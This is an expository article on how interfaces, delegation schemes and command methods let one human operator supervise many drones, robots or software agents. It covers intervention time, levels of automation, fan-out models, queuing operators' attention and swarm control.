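# Interface and control design for one operator supervising many autonomous agents

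## The operator's task and the time available for it

Engineers increasingly put one person in charge of many autonomous machines or programs. That person may supervise drones above a search area, driverless cars in a city, or software agents that write and test code. Interface and control design determines what the person sees, which commands they can give, and what the machines or programs may do without approval. Much of the difficulty is that a person who divides their attention among many machines tends to learn of faults late, and some faults need a quick response.

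An *agent* is a robot, vehicle or program that pursues a task for some time without step-by-step instructions. The *operator* is the person who is responsible for supervising the agents and can command them. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) uses "operator" only for someone who controls low-level actions, such as a robot's motors, and calls the person who judges the whole mission a supervisor, but acknowledges that there is no strict boundary between the two. The wider definition used here is more useful for groups of agents, since the same person may do both within a minute.

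Many agents under one operator can form a fleet or a swarm. In a *fleet*, the agents work on separate tasks, as when ten robots each search their own part of a collapsed building. In a *swarm*, the group's behaviour arises from local rules and exchanges between neighbours. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, a 2015 survey by Kolling, Walker and colleagues, describes a flocking model based on three distances. Each member backs away from neighbours that are too close, lines up with those a little farther off, and moves toward those farther still. Depending on the distances and the starting positions, the group may mill about, travel in parallel, or turn in a ring without any member having an instruction to form one.

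If one robot gets stuck in a fleet whose members work independently, the operator can find and free it without disturbing the others. But if a swarm drifts off course, there may be no faulty robot to find, and an order to one member can move its neighbours too.

How fast the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, n, depends on whether one command can cover them all and how much they depend on one another. Kolling and colleagues describe this growth in the notation that computer scientists use for the complexity of algorithms. If the robots are independent and each needs the same attention, the effort is of order n, written O(n), so doubling the number of robots doubles the work. A command that covers any number of robots at once, such as a search area drawn on a map, takes a fixed amount of effort, O(1). The worst case is a group whose members depend on one another but cannot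 coordinate by themselves, such as robots that push a box together under an operator's control. The effort then grows faster than n, because each new robot adds dependencies for the operator to manage. A swarm can come close to O(1), which is much of its appeal, but only while the operator can treat it as a single unit. Splitting it into parts with separate orders raises the effort toward O(n) or beyond. Even when a swarm needs only one command, someone still has to work out what it is doing.

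### Supervisory control and the intervention window

One operator cannot steer forty drones by hand but can manage them through *supervisory control*, a term whose standard definition comes from Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT. A person gives a computer instructions from time to time and receives a steady flow of information back, while the computer runs the control loop by repeatedly measuring, comparing the result with a target, and correcting. A drone's autopilot does this many times a second to stay level. The operator works in a slower loop around it, setting goals, watching, and stepping in. Because the fast corrections happen on board, a slow radio link does not make the drone unstable, but it does delay the operator's instructions and the reports of their results.

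Kolling and colleagues give three reasons for keeping a human operator. The operator may recognise and make up for the automation's shortcomings, may have information that the robots lack, and may need to tell them that the mission's goals have changed. Each is a reason to intervene, and an intervention has five steps. The operator notices that something is wrong, understands what it is, decides what to do and gives a command, and then the agents respond. All five steps must fit inside the *intervention window*, the time between the first sign of a problem and the last moment when intervening can still prevent the harm.

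Suppose a group of delivery drones begins to drift toward an airport while the operator is looking at something else. In this example, whose figures are illustrative, the operator takes 20 seconds to notice the drift, 25 to work out that the cause is wind and not a faulty compass, 10 to decide to turn the drones back, and 5 to send the command. The drones then need 30 seconds to turn, for a total of 90 seconds. If they would otherwise reach the airport in two minutes, they turn back with 30 seconds to spare. If they would reach it in one minute, the command goes out too late for them to turn, even though the operator has made no mistake.

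Improving only one of the operator's four steps cannot save the missing 30 seconds. An alarm that cut noticing time to zero would leave a total of 70 seconds, and instant understanding, with noticing time unchanged, would leave 65. The designer must therefore shorten at least two steps or get the drones to turn sooner. The 90-second total also assumes that the operator is free to respond immediately. If another drone needs 40 seconds of attention first, the total rises to 130 seconds and misses the two-minute window as well.

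The steps need not run in order. An operator can halt an agent first and look for the cause afterwards if halting is safe. It usually is for a coding agent, which can sit idle, but not for a fixed-wing drone, which cannot stop in the air.

Displays mainly affect the time the operator takes to notice and understand a problem. A well-placed alarm can shorten both stages, while a wall of forty video feeds can lengthen them. A summary of the whole group may speed up noticing but hide the detail the operator needs in order to understand the problem. The control method mainly affects the time the operator takes to give commands and the time the agents take to respond. Circling a group on a map takes one gesture, where forty separate orders might take minutes, but a swarm in which an order spreads from neighbour to neighbour may take longer to settle than a single robot takes to turn. The delegation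 scheme, which divides decisions between the operator and the agents, can remove the operator's deciding and commanding for problems the agents can handle. For other problems, it tends to lengthen understanding, because the operator has not been following the situation.

The time available to the operator can also shrink. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents that choose their own sources and tools, keep memories between sessions and hand work to other agents. They argue that these handovers raise the pace and scale of activity and leave less time between a failure and its consequences. They also argue that opaque agents that keep adapting erode the operator's understanding of how the system works. If so, the operator needs more time to understand the system just when less is available. They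 base these arguments on the properties of such systems and leave measuring the supervision problem to later studies with human subjects.

### Levels of automation

The oldest way to describe a delegation scheme is to place it on a scale. Sheridan and Verplank defined ten *levels of automation* for remotely operated machines, from fully manual to fully automatic. At the lower levels, the computer offers options or recommends one. At level five, it acts on its choice once the person approves. At level six, it acts unless the person stops it in time, which is called management by exception. At higher levels, it acts first and informs the person afterwards, if at all.

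Moving from level five to level six changes what happens when the operator is slow to answer. At level five the agents wait, so a late answer leaves them idle, which can itself do harm if the problem is getting worse. At level six the agents go ahead if the operator hasn't responded when the time window closes, even if the operator is still reading.

A single number per system cannot show, for example, that a computer gathers all the information but makes none of the choices. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. A drone fleet might have full automation for acquiring information, a good deal for analysing it and almost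 none for choosing an action. The stages correspond roughly to the steps of an intervention, so a designer can ask which part of the operator's 90 seconds a given piece of automation is meant to save.

According to the same paper, automation changes what people do rather than simply taking work away. This matters more for the operator than the scale does. The person who used to fly the drone now watches it fly, which is hard to do well.

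### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

*Situation awareness* means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who defined it this way, calls these three levels perception, comprehension and projection. For example, an operator might perceive that three drones have a fifth of their charge left, comprehend that this will not get them home, and project that they will come down in the river in about four minutes. As Hussein and Abbass explain, researchers commonly measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation at random moments and asking the operator questions about it. The method is direct, but it does not carry over to real missions, where nobody can freeze events or know the right answers in advance.

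Automation can erode awareness at each level. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine, hiding the symptoms from the pilot until the autopilot itself failed. The jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. This is an example of the *out-of-the-loop problem*, in which people whom automation has removed from direct control are slower to detect a failure and less able to deal with it. Kaber and Endsley attribute the problem to lapses of vigilance, excessive trust in the computer, lost awareness and the decay of manual skill.

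In a well-known experiment, *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) linked the problem to situation awareness. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and then made the program fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how far people's awareness fell depended largely on how much control they had kept beforehand. Endsley and Kiris judged the most likely cause to be the shift from active to passive processing. Someone who only checks a route may not build up the picture of the situation that comes from working it out. The automation saved time on ordinary decisions, but people then used more of the intervention window to decide what to do when it failed.

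If passivity is the problem, one remedy is to leave people part of the work. Kaber and Endsley tested ten divisions of labour on thirty university students, who had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. In some trials the experimenters imitated failures by switching the students to manual control three times, for a minute each. In others they froze the display to test awareness. Students eliminated the most boxes when the computer helped carry out actions but left the strategy to them, and fewer when it also helped devise the strategy. But they missed the most boxes under fully manual control, so the result doesn't support removing automation altogether. Since the experimenters handed control back to the students, the simulated failures tested recovering from a problem more than noticing one.

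Designers should not choose a level of automation from a scale alone. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few studies had systematically tested degrees of automation, and that their results were somewhat mixed. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber's own later criticism of the evidence, agree with him that models based on levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems. A safer guide seems to be the general tension that Endsley (2017) calls the automation conundrum in *From Here to Autonomy*: the more reliable the automation becomes, the less aware its operators are, and the less likely they are to take over successfully when they must.

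These experiments gave each person one automated system to look after. An operator of many agents is out of the loop with nearly all of them nearly all the time, because attending to one takes attention away from the others. Aviation records suggest how much this could matter. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, reviews an analysis of 143 incidents reported to an American aviation safety database between 1986 and 1992. Failure to monitor was the most common error of awareness, and it happened most often because of distraction by another task. Someone supervising forty agents always has other tasks that could distract them from monitoring any one agent.

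### Four answers

Designers have responded in four broad ways, each of which divides the operator's time differently. In the most cautious, the operator attends to agents one at a time. This helps the operator understand the details of what each agent is doing, but the whole operation is limited by *fan-out*, the number of agents one person can keep working. Designers who find that limit too low may let the operator command the group as a single unit. The operator then gives far fewer commands, but may no longer know what any one agent is doing.

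Other designs let the operator set goals and leave the agents to work out how to achieve them. Many small problems then never reach the operator, but those that do come with little context. The last approach is to set limits before launch, such as areas the agents may not enter or actions they may not take. If somebody foresaw the problem, the decision is already made when it arises, which is a large advantage when the operator would have only a few seconds to act.

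## The case for attending to agents one at a time

An operator who deals with one agent can look through its camera or read its log, work out what went wrong, and give an order to that agent alone. If the order is wrong, it affects only that agent, and the operator can watch whether it recovers before moving on. When an order goes to a whole group, a correction that suits one drifting drone may be wrong for thirty-nine others that were flying well.

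The limits of human attention also favour this approach. People can switch quickly between complex problems but solve only one at a time (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*). Hard problems that arrive together therefore form a queue, whatever the display looks like, so it makes sense to design for handling them in turn. The designer can build agents that need help less often, shorten each episode of help, and choose well which agent gets help next.

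### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

*Neglect time* is how long an agent works acceptably without the operator's attention. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) describes a robot's effectiveness as high just after the operator has dealt with it and falling from then on. Neglect time is how long it takes to drop below the lowest level the designer will accept. One example in the paper is a robot that travels in a given compass direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Planting more trees shortens its neglect time without any change to the robot, so a figure measured in an open field does not apply in a forest.

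*Interaction time* is how long the operator must attend to an agent to restore acceptable performance. Pressing buttons is usually a small part of it. Olsen and Goodrich divide the work into choosing an agent, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and translating the plan into commands. They suspect that understanding the situation is the main limit on how many robots one person can run, however capable the robots become.

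These two times determine an operator's fan-out. Suppose a drone flies acceptably for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help. Each cycle lasts 300 seconds and takes up 30 seconds of the operator's time, or a tenth of it. Olsen and Goodrich call this fraction the robot's attention demand, and fan-out is one divided by it:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

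For these drones, fan-out is 270/30 + 1 = 10. The operator spends 30 seconds with each drone in turn, and the first needs help again just as the operator finishes with the tenth.

Under that schedule, the operator never rests, and no two drones ever need help at once. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping to that limit would leave this operator with seven drones.

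Doubling neglect time to 540 seconds or halving interaction time to 15 seconds raises fan-out to 19 under the formula, but the two changes are not equally good for the intervention window. Halving interaction time gets each drone out of trouble sooner, while doubling neglect time makes trouble rarer but leaves the operator out of touch with each drone for longer.

Olsen and Goodrich also warn against lengthening neglect time for its own sake. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next rock, so the operator can ignore it for longer, but it also takes longer to do its job. A robot that took instructions in formal logic might work alone for hours, but writing them could take so long that the operator would be worse off. Autonomy and interface have to improve together, which is why Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues consider both in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking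 Environments* (2005) when they ask how much free time a robot leaves its operator for other robots.

### Testing the estimate

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) tested the idea in simulated mazes. People sent robots to find hidden targets by dragging each robot's goal across a map, which showed only the areas robots had already visited. All the robots had the same controls but handled obstacles differently. A "simple" robot stopped at the first one. A "bounce" robot deflected off it and kept trying to get closer to its goal. A "plan" robot sensed nearby obstacles and worked out a path around them.

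At first, Olsen and Wood measured neglect time without an operator. They put robots in random places, gave them random goals, and timed how long they kept making progress. People actually left the robots alone for much less time than this. Videotapes showed people redirecting robots that were heading for dead ends, well before the robots stopped. People also set short, easy goals because they did not trust the robots to get around obstacles.

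Olsen and Wood therefore switched to *activity time*, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. They divide it by interaction time to get fan-out. Their equation has no "+ 1" because activity time already includes any work the robot does while the operator is dealing with it. The difference matters for robots that stand still during an interaction. If the drones in the example just hovered while they received help, the operator could keep only nine working.

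To measure fan-out directly, Olsen and Wood gave people more robots than anyone could use and counted how many were active on average. Some paid volunteers hardly tried, so the researchers began holding races with cash prizes. Eight people ran eight races in each competition, with 18 robots and 10 targets per maze. In the results below, interaction effort is activity time divided by fan-out.

| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Interaction effort, 35% obstacles | Interaction effort, 22% obstacles |
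|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 3.06 | 2.88 |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.77 | 3.38 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 9.09 | 2.88 | 2.69 |

More capable robots and emptier mazes raised fan-out, as expected. If the equation is right, interaction effort should depend on the controls and stay the same for all three robots. Olsen and Wood found no statistically significant difference in effort among the robots. Effort rose by 25% to 46% when they reduced the screen's resolution so that people had to scroll around the maze, as it should if it measures interface quality.

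The test is weaker than it looks because Olsen and Wood never measured interaction time. They calculated it from the equation they were testing and checked whether it stayed steady, which it sometimes did not. When they sped up the bounce robots in one competition, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 and interaction effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. They suggest that part of the effort goes into keeping track of the other robots, so effort per robot falls when fewer are running.

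If that is right, the simple formula overstates fan-out for large fleets. In the drone example, if monitoring the other nine drones adds 10 seconds to each interaction, fan-out drops from 10 to 270/40 + 1 = 7.75.

Measured fan-out can also be too low for reasons unrelated to attention. When all the robots started in one corner of the maze, people could not get many of them moving because there was no room. A designer who saw only the fan-out figure might have blamed the controls.

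More recent work suggests that the main problem is overestimation. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, treat a robot's ability as only an upper limit on fan-out. In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated it. In their own model, achieved fan-out falls further below the limit as the gap grows between the robots' actual ability and people's estimates of it. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, splits neglect time into the robot's capability and the operator's strategy for dividing attention, and reports more accurate predictions across three experiments. If an operator keeps checking drones that don't need help, improving the autopilot gains little, and helping the operator learn what the drones can handle may raise fan-out more.

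### When agents have to wait

The original formula also assumes that help arrives the moment an agent needs it. Cummings and Mitchell add *waiting time*, the delay before the operator begins to deal with an agent that needs attention:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits 24 seconds for its 30 seconds of help, fan-out falls from 10 to 6 (270/54 + 1). An agent may wait because the operator is busy with another or has not noticed that anything is wrong.

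The formula counts both delays as lost attention. That is reasonable when the operator sits idle because a fault has gone unnoticed, but less reasonable when agents are queuing, because the operator is then busy getting another agent back to work. The result is best read as a cautious ceiling. Cummings and Mitchell present it as an upper limit and do not claim that it predicts exactly how many vehicles a person could control.

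The delay estimates came from an experiment with twelve people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated aircraft that were attacking air defences, using one of four displays. The plainest was a table of times and targets. The second put the same information on a coloured timeline, and the third also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. With the fourth, which was the most automated, the aircraft armed and fired their weapons by themselves when the rules of engagement allowed it, unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that called for replanning and one with thirteen.

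Unnoticed problems caused the most waiting. Cummings and Mitchell report a mean of 263.7 seconds for them, compared with 35.0 seconds for queues. The time from selecting an aircraft to sending it a solution averaged 81.5 seconds. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including waits cut the estimated capacity by 36% for the most automated display and by up to 67% for the others.

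People who received recommendations from the computer still kept rearranging the schedule to smooth out busy periods that might come later, and meanwhile overlooked aircraft that needed help now.

The comparison between displays is fragile because only three people used each one, and Cummings and Mitchell caution against generalising from so few. They also had to infer what people had noticed. They counted an aircraft's problem as unnoticed if the operator was doing nothing, so someone who was thinking without touching the mouse would have counted as unaware. Even so, the gap between 264 and 35 seconds is wide enough to suggest that designers who focus only on queues are working on the smaller problem.

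Averages are also a poor guide to whether help arrives in time. A mean wait of 24 seconds could come from ten waits of 24 seconds each, or from nine immediate responses and one wait of four minutes. Fan-out is the same in both cases. If the agents' faults become harmful after two minutes, the operator prevents all the harm in the first case but responds too late to one fault in the second.

### Consent and exception

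A designer also has to decide what an agent does while it waits for the operator. Under *management by consent*, the agent acts only after the operator approves, so every decision takes some of the operator's attention. Management by exception lengthens neglect time by letting the agent carry on without approval.

Management by exception can save a lot of time when the agents are usually right, but its deadlines are harder to meet with several agents. If an operator spends 40 seconds rerouting one drone, another drone's 30-second veto period can open and close before the operator sees it.

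In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had twelve people control one, two or four simulated aircraft manually, by consent and by exception. The computer's advice was always correct for some people and correct 95% of the time for others, and nobody knew beforehand which they would get. Control by consent had clear performance advantages over the other two methods, but its effect on people's ratings of their workload, awareness and trust depended on the number of aircraft and the quality of the advice.

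Consent's advantage may come partly from making people look at each decision. Someone who has seen nineteen good recommendations in a row has little reason to examine the twentieth. Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, note that people are less likely to detect a failure when the automation's reliability has been constant. Having to approve an action gives some protection against this, but the protection weakens if people receive so many requests that they approve them without reading.

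Management by exception had the smallest loss of capacity among Cummings and Mitchell's four displays, which seems to conflict with Ruff and colleagues' results, but the two experiments tested different things. In Cummings and Mitchell's, the software handled only arming and firing, which it could check against explicit rules, and people still planned the routes. No version had the aircraft prepare to fire and then wait for approval. Ruff and colleagues gave some people advice that was sometimes wrong, and a second look is most useful in that situation.

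A fleet can use both schemes. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes the choice for software agents as balancing the burden of interrupting a person against the risk of letting the agent act alone, including the risk of irreversible errors. On that reasoning, a coding agent could edit a draft on its own branch unless someone objects, but should wait for approval before deleting a customer database.

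### Choosing the next agent

When several agents need help at once, the operator or the system has to decide which one gets it. Olsen and Goodrich describe a few ways to do this. The interface can show the robots in strict rotation, as a security system cycles through its cameras. This spares the operator the effort of choosing, but the operator may miss a problem with one robot while the interface is showing another. If the interface shows every robot and lets the operator choose, the choices tend to be better but take longer, and the time grows with the number of robots.

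Software can instead estimate each robot's need for attention and send the operator to the neediest. This method is only as good as its estimates. If the software measures need by lack of progress, it will keep sending the operator to a robot with a broken wheel, though the best course may be to abandon it. Similarly, a security system that flags movement will keep directing a guard's attention to trees on a windy night. The operator may also take longer to understand a robot's situation when it is not clear why the software chose that robot.

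A better estimate would measure how much good the operator's help would do. Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multirobot Assistance*, treat the choice of which robot to help as a *restless bandit* problem. A bandit problem involves choosing repeatedly among options whose rewards are uncertain. In the restless version, the options change even when nobody chooses them, as a robot can get stuck or free itself while the operator is helping another.

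Solving such a problem exactly means considering every combination of the robots' conditions. Ten robots with five possible conditions each have almost ten million combinations. The software can avoid this by calculating a *Whittle index* separately for each condition of each robot, which takes only fifty calculations. The index is the reward for leaving the robot alone that would make helping and not helping equally attractive. It is large for a robot that would gain a lot from help, so the operator goes to the robot with the largest index. The index does not make sense for every restless bandit problem, but Dahiya and colleagues derive conditions under which it can guide the operator.

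### Agents that search, work or ask

A stuck robot usually needs someone to help it, but a software agent often has other options. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) considers a manager with several agents, each arranging a different purchase. One agent is missing a detail, the longest acceptable delivery time. The answer may be in the records of earlier orders, or only the manager may know it. The agent can search the records, ask the manager, or continue with work that does not depend on the answer, such as comparing prices.

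The model divides time into short periods. In each period, an agent can either search or work, even while a question is pending. If a search succeeds before the manager gets to the question, the agent withdraws the question. The manager is available only in some periods and answers at most one question at a time. The model assigns a penalty to every search, interruption, answer and period of delay, and the penalty for delay is larger for urgent tasks. A central controller makes all the decisions for the group and tries to minimize the expected total penalty.

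Whether to keep searching depends on the chance that the next search will succeed. Let p be the probability that the answer is in the records, and α the probability that a single search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

The denominator is the probability that k searches in a row fail, either because the answer is not in the records or because every search missed it. The numerator is the probability that the answer is there, k searches miss it, and the next one finds it. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 0.30 chance of success. The chance falls to 0.21 after one failure and 0.14 after two, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer is not in the records.

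An agent with no other work should therefore search until a certain number of searches have failed, and then ask. That number depends on the cost of interrupting the manager. Wang and colleagues give an example with the same p and α in which a period of delay costs 1, an answer costs 1, a search costs 0.1, and the manager is available half the time. The agent should ask at once if an interruption costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after three if it costs 8. Once it has asked, it should keep searching whenever the manager is unavailable, until five searches have failed.

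An agent can do better to ask for help sooner when it has other work to do. If it still has prices to compare, it can send its question immediately and compare them while the manager answers, whereas a search would delay the comparison. An agent with no other work loses little by trying a promising search first. In one of the examples, a single unit of extra work raises the probability that the manager has to answer from 0.50 to 0.75. How often an agent asks for help is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses the operator's time.

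#### Why a ranking of agents can fail

The controller could score each task based on that task alone, and the manager could always answer the task with the highest score. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is optimal for every group of tasks. Their counterexample has only three tasks.

Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period and a 75% chance that its answer is in the records. Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance that its answer is there. Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and its answer is not in the records. The agents have no other work, a single search shows whether an answer is there, and the manager is always available.

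With only A and B, the manager should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.100 compared with 6.135 for answering B first. B will probably fail to find its own answer in the meantime, but its waiting adds little to the total. When C joins them, the manager should answer B first, for an expected total cost of 7.360 compared with 7.650 for answering A first. A will probably find its own answer while the manager helps B, which leaves the manager free for C. If the manager answered A first, B and C would probably both still be waiting afterwards.

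Tasks A and B have not changed, so a score computed from each task alone must rank them the same way in both cases and will be wrong in one. The same limit applies to any such index when agents can search for their own answers. In this example, however, choosing the wrong task first adds only a little to the cost, less than 1% with two tasks and about 4% with three. Wang and colleagues accept that approximate rankings can still be useful.

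Their own method looks at tasks in pairs. It calculates the lowest possible loss for each task with a manager to itself, and for each pair of tasks that share one. The difference is the extra loss from sharing. For example, suppose two tasks can only wait for the manager, who is available half the time. If each period of delay adds a loss of 4 for one task and 1 for the other, the manager should answer the more urgent one first. The other then waits two extra periods on average, which adds a loss of 2. Summing these extra losses gives an estimate of the loss each decision will cause across the whole group, without solving the full problem.

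#### How well it worked

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each. Its cost was 0.07% above the best possible on average and 1.87% above in the worst case. Its average cost was also lower than that of three common rules: 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than asking in random order.

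Most of that saving remained without the pairwise prices. A version that left them out, weighing each task as though it had the manager to itself, averaged only 1.24% above the best possible cost. Deciding sensibly whether each agent should search or ask is nearly enough for a handful of agents. Coordination becomes more valuable as the group grows, and in simulations with 48 tasks the pairwise prices saved 12.1%.

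They also ran the method with real language-model agents, each of which had to choose the cheapest supplier that could deliver in time. A script played the manager. When searching was expensive, the pairwise prices saved an average of 11.2% if the manager was available in only a quarter of the periods, and nothing if the manager was always available. The 11.2% average comes from only ten groups of tasks, and the savings varied widely among them. The agents recognised every successful search and got all 640 supplier choices right. Wang and colleagues attribute this accuracy to the design of their documents, and do not take it as evidence that agents are this reliable in general.

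The model also leaves out much of what makes supervision hard. Every answer and every successful search is correct, and no agent acts on a guess. The controller is given the probability that an answer is in the records, the probability that a search finds it, and how often the manager is available. When Wang and colleagues gave it wrong values for these, the average cost stayed within 0.74% of the best possible, but in one case the cost was more than 10% above it. They also note that people often answer several questions in one sitting, which the model does not allow.

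The model also leaves out the intervention window. Each period of delay adds the same penalty, and an answer is useful however late it arrives. A designer could give urgent tasks a very high delay penalty, which would usually move them up the queue. But a controller that keeps the average penalty low could still let a single question wait past the point where the answer would prevent harm.

### Errors that no agent reports

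An agent that has not detected its own mistake will not ask for help, so no method of ordering agents' questions will bring that mistake to the operator's attention. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that is closing in on its target at full speed but heading into a dead end. By its own measure of progress, the robot is doing very well. In their experiments, people often spotted such problems and stepped in before the robot detected anything wrong, but only because they were watching robots that had not asked for help. Software agents can go wrong in a less visible way. Foster describes failures that build up through a series of decisions, each of which looks reasonable when the agent makes it.

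This objection is hard to dismiss because Cummings and Mitchell found that unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting. A defender of one-at-a-time supervision can reply that something other than the agent should look for its errors. A separate program could compare a drone's position with its planned route, or run tests on a coding agent's work. Such checks would catch many errors that the agents miss, but only the kinds that somebody thought to check for, and a poorly designed check will send the operator to investigate false alarms, such as trees moving in the wind.

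The operator can also set aside time to inspect agents that seem to be doing well. Suppose each drone that needs 30 seconds of help in every 300 also gets a 10-second inspection once per cycle. Each drone then takes 40 seconds of the operator's time per cycle. Five drones keep the operator busy two-thirds of the time, and a sixth would push the figure past 70%. With regular inspections, the fleet is therefore limited to five drones, half the original fan-out of ten.

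If the operator spaces the visits evenly, they check each drone every 150 seconds. In the earlier example of drones drifting toward an airport, the operator had two minutes, and everything after noticing the drift took 70 seconds, so they had to notice it within 50 seconds. Checking every 150 seconds would catch about one in three such drifts in time, even if the operator recognised every drift at a glance. The same routine would give the operator many chances to find a coding agent's mistake that does no harm until someone releases the code the next day.

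## The case for commanding the group as one

The operator in the example could supervise only five drones because each needed regular inspection, and no refinement of that routine would let one person supervise a hundred. Giving each of a hundred drones 30 seconds of attention takes 50 minutes, and an operator who also has to prevent collisions must watch 4,950 pairs. Giving one command to the whole group avoids both tasks, provided that the drones can divide the work and avoid collisions by themselves.

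Kolling and colleagues, using Michael Lewis's way of comparing operators' effort, treat fan-out as a special case that covers robots working independently. Two operators can run twice as many such robots as one can. If the robots depend on one another, a second operator helps less, because the two people must also coordinate their orders. Software that manages the dependencies is a better solution, because it lets one person treat the group as a unit.

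Pendleton (2013), in *Human-Swarm Interaction*, found that operators' workload stayed stable as a swarm grew, as this argument predicts, but varied with the style of interaction. The survey distinguishes four ways to command a swarm: choosing a behaviour, setting parameters, changing the environment and steering leaders. All four spare the operator from directing each robot, but they differ in how quickly and exactly the operator can correct an error.

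### Choosing a behaviour

The operator picks a behaviour, such as gathering in one place or spreading out, from a library, and the interface transmits the choice to the robots. Each robot already stores the program for that behaviour and switches to it when the message arrives. The message is short, so a weak radio link can carry it, and a broadcast can switch a hundred robots at almost the same moment. The group may take much longer to settle into its new pattern, and some swarms settle sooner if the operator waits before giving the order.

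The command library limits how precisely the operator can correct the group. If a group of drones is drifting toward an airport and the only commands are to gather, spread out or stop, the operator cannot order it to move 200 metres west. Between orders, the operator also relies on the robots to avoid obstacles and stay in contact on their own.

To choose well, an operator needs some idea of what each behaviour will do in the surroundings. Kolling and colleagues describe an experiment on whether people can learn to predict this. Simulated robots started at random positions among obstacles, and people chose either a dispersing or a gathering behaviour, trying to cover as much of the area as possible. Over 50 trials, the average share of correct choices rose from 60%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing, to 80%. Even with only two options, people still chose wrongly about one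 time in five, and a wrong choice affects every robot. Adding behaviours to the library would allow finer corrections but give the operator more to learn.

### Setting parameters

The operator can also keep the same program running and change its parameters. In the flocking model with three distances, for example, changing the distance at which members line up with their neighbours can turn a milling group into one that travels in parallel. The interface sends the new value to all the robots, which can apply it at once. But the value governs how robots react to their neighbours, so the group changes only after many of these reactions add up. Adjusting parameters suits an operator who wants the group a little tighter or looser. It is a poor way to send the group to a particular place, and the results can be hard to predict.

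For these reasons, designers have mostly fixed the parameters before launch, and Kolling and colleagues found few studies of operators who changed them during a mission. In *Fluidic Body*, Eguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2026) tried to make the changes easier to predict by having small tabletop robots imitate a fluid. The robots fill an area that the operator marks out with the outline of one hand. The fluid's viscosity controls how strongly each robot matches its neighbours' velocity, and its density controls the spacing. An open hand lowers both, so the robots spread out and flow around obstacles. A closed hand raises both, so they pack into a stiff mass that can push things.

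Eguchi and colleagues first tested the settings in simulation, with 16 robots following a scripted route and no operator. With the soft setting, all the robots got past the obstacles in 49 of 50 trials, but they delivered an object in only 18 of 50. With the hard setting, they delivered the object every time, but all of them got past the obstacles in only 35 trials. No single setting was best for both tasks, which is the main reason to let an operator change the setting.

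Seventeen people then guided the simulated robots in virtual reality with both the fluid controller and a standard one, in which each robot followed a joint of the hand. In one task, they had to push an object out of the way and then bring all the robots through the gap. Everyone finished within two minutes with the fluid controller, but only eight did with the standard one. When people had only to avoid obstacles or only to push an object, the controllers did not differ significantly in success rate or time. The advantage appeared when the job changed partway through, as the simulation would suggest. Changing the parameters may not explain all of the advantage, because the fluid controller also planned paths around obstacles and spread the robots evenly under the hand.

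### Changing the environment

The operator can also direct robots by placing physical or virtual markers in their surroundings. A virtual beacon has a position and a range, and any robot that comes within range follows its instruction. Virtual pheromones work similarly but fade with time, like the scent trails of ants. Kolling and colleagues cite simulations in which operators used these pheromones to control up to 50,000 robots.

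A beacon keeps working after the operator has turned to something else. One beacon beside a dangerous passage can redirect every robot that reaches it for the rest of the mission, whereas an operator who selects robots has to select each new arrival. But a beacon has no effect on robots outside its range, and a badly placed one keeps misdirecting robots until somebody removes it. The operator can choose exactly where to place a beacon but not which robots respond, so a circle drawn around one straying drone will also affect any healthy drones nearby.

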